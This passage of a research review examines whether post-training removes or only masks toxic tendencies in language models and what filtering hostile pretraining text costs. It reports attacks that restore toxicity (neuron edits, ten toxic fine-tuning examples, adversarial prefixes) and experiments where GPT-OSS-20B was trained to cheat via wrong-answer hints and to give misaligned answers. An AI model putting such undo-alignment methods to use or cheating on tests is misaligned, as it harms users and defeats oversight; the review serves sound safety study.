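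Chatbots receive instructions like these, often called a system prompt, with each user message. The instructions can change a model's behaviour immediately without altering its weights. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions xAI blamed, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When that post was extremist, Grok copied its tone. Similarly, base models in the HAVOC test continued toxic openings with toxic text.

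The timing supports xAI's account, since the posts that caused the outcry followed the update. But the company had an obvious interest in blaming a temporary mistake. It also rebuilt the surrounding system when it removed the instructions, so Grok's recovery can't be attributed to their removal alone. The account also explains only what triggered the behaviour. None of the quoted instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from Grok's training or from the posts it was answering.

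Separating these influences would take two comparisons. Running the same version of Grok on the same posts with and without the old instructions would measure the instructions' effect. Giving those instructions and posts to other models would show whether Grok's training had made it unusually likely to produce hostile replies.

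## Whether post-training removes hostile tendencies or suppresses them

Post-training may make a model less toxic by removing the tendency or only by masking it, and the model's ordinary replies look the same either way. The repair of Gemma with DPO hinted at masking, because afterward the model rarely began a distressed answer but often continued one that researchers had started for it. Researchers have traced toxicity further inside a network than any other trait, so studies of toxicity show more clearly what post-training changes.

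### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic words. This is an old and small model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 units called neurons, and each neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v. The neuron compares the incoming activations x with its key, then adds its value to the model's activations in proportion to the match. Together, the neurons in a layer add

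m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ).

The function σ lets positive numbers through and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the words that a neuron promotes.

To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe correctly classified about 94% of the comments held back for testing. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted obscenities, and others insults such as "hypocritical" and "coward". On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme toxicity, GPT-2's average toxicity score from Perspective was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's activations lowered it to 0.305.

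The team then trained GPT-2 with DPO on toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the score to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

DPO mainly changed the activations that reached the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that made the activations match those neurons' key vectors less closely, so the neurons became less active. Much of the shift came from nearly idle neurons, which in GPT-2 have a slightly negative output instead of zero. DPO nudged many of these neurons' value vectors in the direction opposite to the shift. Because each value vector is multiplied by the neuron's negative output, these nudges contributed to the shift.

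Lee and colleagues undid all this by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that a wider range of inputs would activate them. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This looks like masking, because a usable trace of the toxicity remained in the model. But multiplying those keys by ten would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 partly reflects the size of the edit. The experiment also lacked a control model trained on less toxic text. Such a model would still need neurons for swear words to predict ordinary dialogue. The experiment is good evidence that DPO left GPT-2 able to write abuse, but weaker evidence about whether it was disposed to, since the prompts invited abuse.

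The small change in the weights may also be specific to DPO and similar methods, which penalise a model for departing far from its original predictions. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the toxic vectors remained.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models and found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. In each model before DPO, they set chosen neurons to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making toxic neurons less active, changing the 256 most toxic ones in this way should have reproduced most of its effect. The scores below come from Detoxify, a different classifier from Lee's, so they are not comparable with Lee's scores.

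| Change to the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four larger groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. The rest was spread across the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons pushed the model less towards toxicity, while the others pushed it slightly more towards it. The drop in toxicity was the difference between these two large, opposing changes.

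Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its output before DPO was positive or slightly negative. DPO had turned down the neurons that pointed towards toxicity and turned up those that pointed away. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and considerably more in two models. This is expected, because the groups exclude every neuron that DPO had changed in a way that promoted toxicity.

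The researchers conclude that harmful abilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. I think this overstates the evidence.

A change that doesn't depend on any one part of the model might be harder to reverse than the one Lee's team undid with seven edits. The four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. With three directions in GPT-2, for different kinds of toxic language, many neurons pointed towards one direction and away from another, and the groups were no longer clear.

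### Bringing toxicity back

A more direct test is to try to make a treated model toxic again. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models treated with DPO and with REPO, their own method, which is meant to erase toxicity from a model's activations.

REPO uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a toxic and a harmless continuation for each prompt. A small classifier is trained to identify which kind of continuation each token comes from, using the last layer's activations at that token. The language model is trained to make the classifier fail. A second part of the training keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model.

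The researchers then fine-tuned the treated models on either 1,000 harmless examples or 10 toxic ones. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Stage | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After treatment | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| After 1,000 harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
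| After 10 toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |

The second test of durability is whether a tendency returns after unrelated training, and fine-tuning on harmless examples is close to that test. It reversed less than 5% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 25% in Gemma, and almost none of REPO's effect in either model. In GPT-2, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples reversed 46% of DPO's effect and 29% of REPO's.

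The results with toxic examples are harder to interpret, because the examples can teach a model new toxicity as well as bring back what it had before. Ten of them might also have made a model that had never been toxic worse, but the experiment didn't test one. Attacks through the prompt have the same problem. One attack searched for a prefix that made the treated model's activations resemble the original's. It raised the toxicity of the DPO-treated GPT-2 to 0.660, well above the original model's 0.513, so it must have done more than restore what DPO had suppressed.

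REPO did not fully remove GPT-2's toxic tendencies either. When the researchers cancelled the average change that REPO had made to the model's activations, its toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308. Doing the same to Gemma had almost no effect. Gemma scored about 42% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both before and after REPO. But a model that no longer separates abuse from ordinary text internally might be worse at recognising abuse.

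REPO is a form of unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a model rather than suppress it. Most work on unlearning concerns dangerous facts, and many of the methods have failed under further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that models had supposedly lost.

Unlearning methods designed to remove facts may also work poorly on toxicity. One of them, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text in a random direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a similar method worked poorly on toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity being spread over many layers. In Mohammadi Sepahvand's comparison, RMU lowered GPT-2's toxicity only to 0.363, while DPO lowered it much further.

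### The pull of the pretraining corpus

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation of why post-training might be easy to undo. Because a model learns from far more text in pretraining than in post-training, they argue, later fine-tuning tends to pull it back towards what it learned first, an effect they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next token probability p, a program can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it into a small file.

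Suppose a model has to compress three sets of text: a huge one from pretraining (D₁), a much smaller one from post-training (D₂), and a still smaller one from later fine-tuning (D₃). As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two. Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and up to a constant factor,

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k × rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

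Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, so the ratio k is about 130. A small amount of further fine-tuning should therefore worsen the model's fit to its post-training data roughly a hundred times as fast as its fit to the pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

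The researchers say their main theoretical limitation is an assumption about how probability is distributed among the texts in each set. A more serious problem is that the theorem weights the sets by size and ignores the order in which the model sees them. Tice and colleagues found that placing documents about AI at the very end of training changed base models more than spreading ten times as many throughout, so size alone doesn't determine how strongly texts affect a model.

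#### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model should move back towards its pretrained state more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier versions' answers. Some gaps were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

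The second prediction, rebound, is that the further a model has moved from its pretrained state, the faster it should return towards it. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models with the most positive or safe training had the best scores at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others. Their scores levelled off after the initial fall.

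Rebound increased with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also increased with more pretraining across versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continue, post-training would be easier to undo in today's much larger models.

However, post-training can remove more of a planted tendency from a larger model than from a smaller one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 40% of a planted brand preference (7.4 of 18.6 points) survived SFT in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% survived in one with 1.3 billion.

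#### Would a return to pretraining mean a return to hostility?

Elasticity would pull a model towards its whole pretraining corpus, and very little of that corpus is hostile. In Mendu and colleagues' tests, base models rarely continued harmless openings with hateful or violent text. An assistant that fully reverted to its base model's behaviour would stop refusing harmful requests and might stop answering questions properly, but it would seldom respond to harmless requests with abuse.

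The rebound experiments don't show otherwise, because the second round of training used negative reviews or unsafe answers. Pretrained models can write both positive and negative reviews, so a model that starts writing more negative ones may just be learning from its latest training data.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning two assistants on harmless instructions. They chose 3,000 of 15,000 examples either at random, by taking those that would change the model's weights most (high gradient), or by taking those with gradients near the middle of the range. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, and how much their predictions differed from those of the base model and the original assistant.

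| Model and examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Distance from base model | Distance from original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, high gradient | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middle | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, high gradient | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

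Before fine-tuning, the success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. The most damaging examples also left the models closest to their base versions, as elasticity predicts. But these examples were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual long replies. Learning to be brief could make a model resemble its base version and also weaken its refusals, which are often polite explanations. The direction of the weight changes was only modestly associated with the direction back to the base model (r between 0.18 and 0.41), and only in some parts of the last layer.

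Training can also have lasting effects on a model whose behaviour has returned to where it started. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned one behaviour and were then trained further until their behaviour returned to its starting level. They still gave the first-stage text a higher probability than the original model did. In one run on film reviews, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 for the original model, −2.893 after 128 steps of first-stage training and −2.874 after 1,024 steps. The last figure makes a typical token about 13% more probable than under the original model. Models with more first-stage training also relearned the behaviour faster.

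These leftovers complicate the idea of masking. An assistant that has become rude may still carry traces of its earlier politeness, so finding traces of rudeness in a polite assistant doesn't show that rudeness is its "real" behaviour. The important questions are which behaviour comes back and how much training that takes.

On the evidence so far, ordinary further training doesn't always bring the old behaviour back. It didn't in Tice and colleagues' models, which had a much longer test than Ji's, but that test measured choices in written scenarios about AI, not toxicity.

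### Differences that appear only with more training

Two models can behave almost identically after SFT and still respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a version of OLMo 2 1B trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy: ordinary web text, web text filtered differently, discussions of values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revisions of those drafts.

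All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. Their general abilities and instruction-following were also about the same, so there was no reason from these results to expect the two models to diverge.

The next stage was DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which mostly reward helpful answers. This weakened every model's refusals, but by different amounts. The table shows the drop in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs of post-training. The first row is a model that went through SFT without first training on the extra 500 million tokens.

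| Last text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The web-text model lost 32.2 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 24.0. The gap also appeared with a training method other than DPO. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the models learned equally well, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. A second arithmetic task and a different model, Pythia 1B, gave similar results.

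#### Why the order matters

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more models on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Under DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the model trained on safety text last and 35.9 points in the model trained on it first. Training on web text after the safety text therefore seems to have removed the benefit.

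This is hard to reconcile with a version of elasticity in which only the amount of text matters, because the two models saw the same text in the same amounts. But it is consistent with Tice and colleagues' results on late documents.

The effect almost disappeared when the researchers started from a version of OLMo 2 that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. The average protection from safety text was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. (These averages include some test prompts that also appeared in the safety text, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points implied by the table.) Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the relative dose. The 500 million tokens of safety text equalled about 1% of the earlier training in the first case, but only 0.0125% in the last. Starting from 49 billion tokens, a dose of 5 million tokens (0.01% of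 the earlier training) also had almost no effect, while 50 million had a clear one.

Part of the decline may have a simpler explanation. The 4-trillion-token models still refused nearly 100% of the AdvBench requests after DPO, so the safety text had almost no drop in refusals to prevent on that test.

If relative dose explains the result, the result still matters for large models. Olmo 3 7B's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% as many as its pretraining. That is more than the 1% that made a difference here, though midtraining normally uses a mixture of texts rather than a single kind.

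#### What this means for hostile text

None of the six models was trained on plain hostile text, such as abusive forum posts. The safety text contained harmful material, but it was always marked as a problem. So Lu's results can't show whether hostile text near the end of pretraining would make refusals easier to erode or have the opposite effect, as in the 4chan experiment.

The protection may not depend much on whether the training text is about harm. After DPO, the model trained on synthetic educational text refused about as often as the safety-text model (p = 0.59), although the benefit was uneven across the tests. The model trained on discussions of values had no consistent protection, even though its training text contained more explicit refusals than the safety-text model's.

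A model can also keep more refusals without being less hostile. The safety-text model refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found little or no difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

The study does show how difficult it is to establish that post-training has removed a tendency. The two models responded very differently to the same training, and Lu and colleagues looked inside them for the cause. DPO had changed the weights of both by almost the same amount, and a probe for refusal did not cleanly separate them. Behavioural tests and probes can therefore miss a difference that matters later.

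### Training a model to recover

Most post-training rewards a model for good answers it writes from scratch. Once the model rarely starts a bad answer, it gets little practice at correcting one. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PEARL that is meant to fix this.

The researchers first trained unwanted behaviour into OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. One version learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. It changed a correct answer to the hinted one 70.3% of the time. Another version, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of unrelated questions.

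PEARL saves the bad answers that a model gives before treatment and cuts them off at random points. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes starts from the prompt alone and sometimes has to continue one of these bad beginnings. Rewarding good continuations trains the model to recover from a bad beginning, a skill that the treated Gemma lacked.

He et al. compared PEARL with SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained all the resulting models further. The figures are percentages of bad answers.

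| Behaviour and stage | SFT | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, after treatment | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Cheating, after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Cheating, after 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| Misaligned answers, after treatment | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Misaligned answers, after 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8 | 6.3 | under 2 |

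Cheating roughly doubled after unrelated training, which suggests that the treatment had masked the tendency, but the treated models may only have been moving back towards their original behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints 26.1% of the time before researchers taught it to cheat. In the other version, unrelated training hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers.

The results for insecure code also suggest that SFT did more than hide the tendency. Even after retraining on 18,000 examples, the SFT-treated model gave misaligned answers half as often as it had before treatment. If SFT had left the whole tendency intact, that much retraining would probably have restored more of it.

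PEARL's durability seems to come from practice with bad beginnings. In one comparison, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave misaligned answers 3.2% of the time after further training on 2,000 examples of insecure code. With PEARL and two bad beginnings per prompt, the rate stayed at or below 0.3%, even after 18,000 examples. PEARL also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of sampled answers.

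On the smaller Qwen3 4B, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because SFT could target the hints directly. An unlearning method that trained the models away from their cheating answers did badly on both. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated 44.7% of the time. Qwen stopped cheating only because it stopped answering sensibly, and it got under 1% of hinted questions right.

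All these behaviours came from brief fine-tuning. A tendency a model picked up over trillions of tokens might be more deeply embedded, and He and colleagues' results don't show whether PEARL would suppress it as well.

### Removal or masking?

The evidence that post-training suppresses hostile tendencies rather than removing them is strongest for the ability to write abuse. Lee's team restored this ability with seven edits, and ten toxic examples brought some of it back after either DPO or REPO. But any model that understands insults probably keeps this ability, even if it never had a hostile disposition. To establish that post-training suppresses a disposition, researchers would need to show that the disposition returns more easily in a model that saw more hostile text.

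There is little evidence on whether post-training removes hostile tendencies or only suppresses them. Unrelated training brought back little toxicity in DPO-treated GPT-2 and about a quarter of it in Gemma 2B. It brought back almost no misalignment in Tice's models or in He's models trained on insecure code. These results suggest that the suppression is durable rather than easily undone, but they don't establish removal, because a different kind of training might still bring the behaviour back. In Lu's models, much depended on the next training stage.

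The distinction matters most for models that people train further. If a company keeps a model's weights private and never changes them, suppression may be enough, as long as users can't get around it with prompts. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the person doing so may not think to check afterwards whether it has become hostile again.

The 4chan models would allow a much better test, because the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one before DPO and less toxic after it. Researchers could train both on the same harmless text and measure their toxicity repeatedly. If elasticity pulls each model back towards its own base version, the 4chan model should gradually lose its advantage and eventually become more toxic than the clean one. If DPO has removed the extra toxicity, the 4chan model should not relapse further or faster than the clean one. Even if the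 4chan model stays less toxic throughout the harmless training, giving both models the same ten toxic examples would show whether it relearns abuse more quickly.

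## What filtering hostile text gains and costs

A developer who doubts that post-training removes hostile tendencies can delete hostile text before pretraining starts. Later fine-tuning can't revive what a model never learned. But the model would also have learned useful things from the deleted pages, such as how to recognise abuse, and filters often misclassify pages.

### What stricter filters changed

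Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided early, detailed figures on this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the text. In the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Their two corpora were C4, without its usual word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code and research papers.

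To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue a set of prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned the models to recognise offensive or hateful statements. They also fine-tuned them to answer questions on subjects unrelated to toxicity. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

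| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | about −9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word from C4's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
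| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but removed 39% of the documents. The model trained on the remaining text was also worse at identifying toxic text, mostly on DynaHate, a set of examples meant to fool classifiers. Its score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's fourth round, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on the machine-written statements in ToxiGen.

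The inverse filter removed the least toxic 8% of the corpus. The resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity on every test, but it also generated the most toxic text. Longpre and colleagues recommend this kind of filter to anyone building a model to detect abuse.

They also tested a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles books, Wikipedia and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% but increased toxic generation by 7.3%. Books may be part of the reason, because they count as high-quality text but contain a lot of profanity and sexual material. Removing them from the Pile reduced toxic generation by 6.2%. But removing the highest-scoring documents from C4 also made the model more toxic, so books can't be the whole explanation. Developers can't rely on a quality filter to reduce hostility as well.

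These figures have two weaknesses. First, Perspective both filtered the text and graded the outputs. Filtering with a word list is a partial check, because it doesn't use Perspective and still reduced toxic generation by a quarter. Second, the researchers didn't test removing the same number of documents at random, so some of the lost ability may come from having less text. In the small models that Trhlik and colleagues trained, deleting harmless sentences reduced language ability about as much as deleting toxic ones.

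Small differences in the table also mean little, because Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single identification test. The trade-off between reducing toxic generation and preserving identification also depends on the corpus. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced toxic generation by 31% and identification by 2.7%.

Later work has confirmed that training on abusive text helps models recognise abuse. But Longpre's team measured toxic generation in models without any post-training, and the 4chan experiment showed that DPO can reverse the ranking of two models. A filter that halves a base model's toxicity may therefore reduce the finished assistant's toxicity by much less, or even increase it.

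### Whose writing the filters remove

Filtering C4 with Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of it, about six times the share of raw web pages that Mendu and colleagues counted as toxic. The two methods define toxicity differently, but a filter that removes a quarter of a corpus to catch a few hateful or violent pages in a thousand must also delete a lot of harmless text.

Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what C4's word list had removed. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes the word "sex", so it removes a page about contraception that uses the word, just as it removes a pornographic one. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the excluded documents by subject and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

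The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 excluded documents containing "lesbian" or "gay". Most were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither, so the list also removed pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage and dating.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. A model trained on tweets labeled the dialects, so it may have mislabeled some web pages, but such errors probably don't explain a gap this wide.

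C4 would contain little African American English even without the filter, though. The dialect's share was 0.07% after filtering, and the removal rates imply that it was only about 0.11% before. Dropping the word list would help, but a developer who wants a model to handle the dialect well would also have to find more text written in it. Dodge and colleagues expect models to do worse on text by and about the groups whose writing the filter removes, but they did not train models to measure the effect.

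Classifiers can be more even-handed than word lists. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. The Perspective classifier removed between 0.11% and 0.13% for every group they examined. But a classifier from the family used to build Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, removed 0.9% for Western women and 0.3% for Western men.

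Quality filters removed far more text about everyone and had the opposite bias. One filter, which favoured pages resembling those linked from Reddit, removed 45% of the sentences naming Western men and 33% of those naming Western women. These results cover only people prominent enough for a database entry, so they may not apply to pages about anyone else.

A more recent audit found that filters differ widely in what they flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. The word list also flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning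 cisgender people. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these figures don't measure what share of all writing about these groups the filters would remove from a corpus.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual rate of false alarms, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The filters also missed hostile text. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, one safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

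A filter can wrongly remove a drag queen's biography and wrongly keep a polite argument for discrimination. Lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier could reduce both, but developers have to test it on text from the groups concerned, because an average error rate would hide errors on a dialect that makes up a thousandth of the corpus.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

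A developer can change what a model learns from a hostile page instead of deleting it. The Safety Pretraining project, led by Maini, used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful pages and to turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The model then turned those conversations into moral lessons written like ordinary educational web pages.

Rewriting a page can add moral context but lose facts. In one example, the original page is a picture caption about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and it notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of history connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the place, the date and the trade in souvenirs. The original was a historical record rather than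 abuse, so there was no hostility to remove.

The rewritten pages account for 10.2 percentage points of the fall in compliance with harmful requests described earlier, the refusals for 8.5 and the moral lessons for 5.1. The moral lessons brought the smallest gain by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although their paper describes it as the largest. The researchers added the materials in a fixed order, and each one's share might be different in another order.

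The researchers got a further large improvement by inserting a special warning token at 5% of positions throughout harmful text. The full method, including these tags, reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with 38.8% with training on ordinary web text. When they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%.

The tags can also help control the finished model. In a procedure called Safe Beam Search, the model drafts several continuations at once, and at each step the program discards the half most likely to produce the warning token next. This takes extra computation whenever the model is used, and whoever runs the model can leave it off, including anyone who downloads an open model.

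Models trained with the added material did about as well as the model trained on raw web text in tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The effect on helpfulness is less clear. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but they found no increase when they tested 300 such requests. Producing the material is a further expense, since the rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

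The harmful requests covered fraud, hacking and physical harm as well as harassment, so the results don't show that the models became kinder. The gains may also be less durable than they look. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues attacked models from the project, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt with fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and were vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour.

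#### Rewriting only the toxic words

The method in *Detoxification for LLM* aims to remove a text's toxicity while preserving its meaning. One language model rewrites the text, and a second, trained on hate speech, identifies words a toxic writer would favour so that the first can avoid them. The method then chooses among several drafts, weighing low toxicity against similarity to the original.

The researchers rewrote a hate speech dataset this way and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. The toxicity figures below are the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. GPT2-XL's score fell from 0.54. The drop from 0.42 given earlier is smaller because it is measured against the best previous methods. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so a higher figure suggests less fluent writing.

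| Model | Toxicity, before | Toxicity, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 30.8% | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.6% | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 32.8% | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 35.1% | 10.7 | 25.0 |

Toxicity fell sharply, but the models got much worse in other ways. Falcon lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. All four models also wrote more repetitively, with the variety of word pairs falling by about half. Some of the drop in toxicity may come from models repeating a few safe phrases.

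Plain rewriting, without the second model, reduced GPT2-XL's toxicity only from 0.54 to 0.48. This fits Trhlik's finding that politely reworded sentences did little to reduce bias. The more aggressive method reduced toxic wording much more, but the same classifier, Detoxify, helped select the rewritten texts and scored the final models.

### When to introduce the safety material

A model might benefit from learning ordinary language before it encounters harmful subjects, much as children usually learn to read before they study atrocities. To test this, Sam and colleagues trained four models on only safe text until they introduced the Safety Pretraining material. One model got this material from the start, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never did.

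With ordinary sampling, the two base models that received the material partway through training were the safest. The test gives a base model the beginning of a harmful text and checks whether the model continues it. The researchers suggest that the safe-only model did worst because a model needs to understand harmful content to reject it. A simpler explanation is that the safe-only model, unlike the other three, had seen no examples of refusals, so it had not learned that one might follow such a text.

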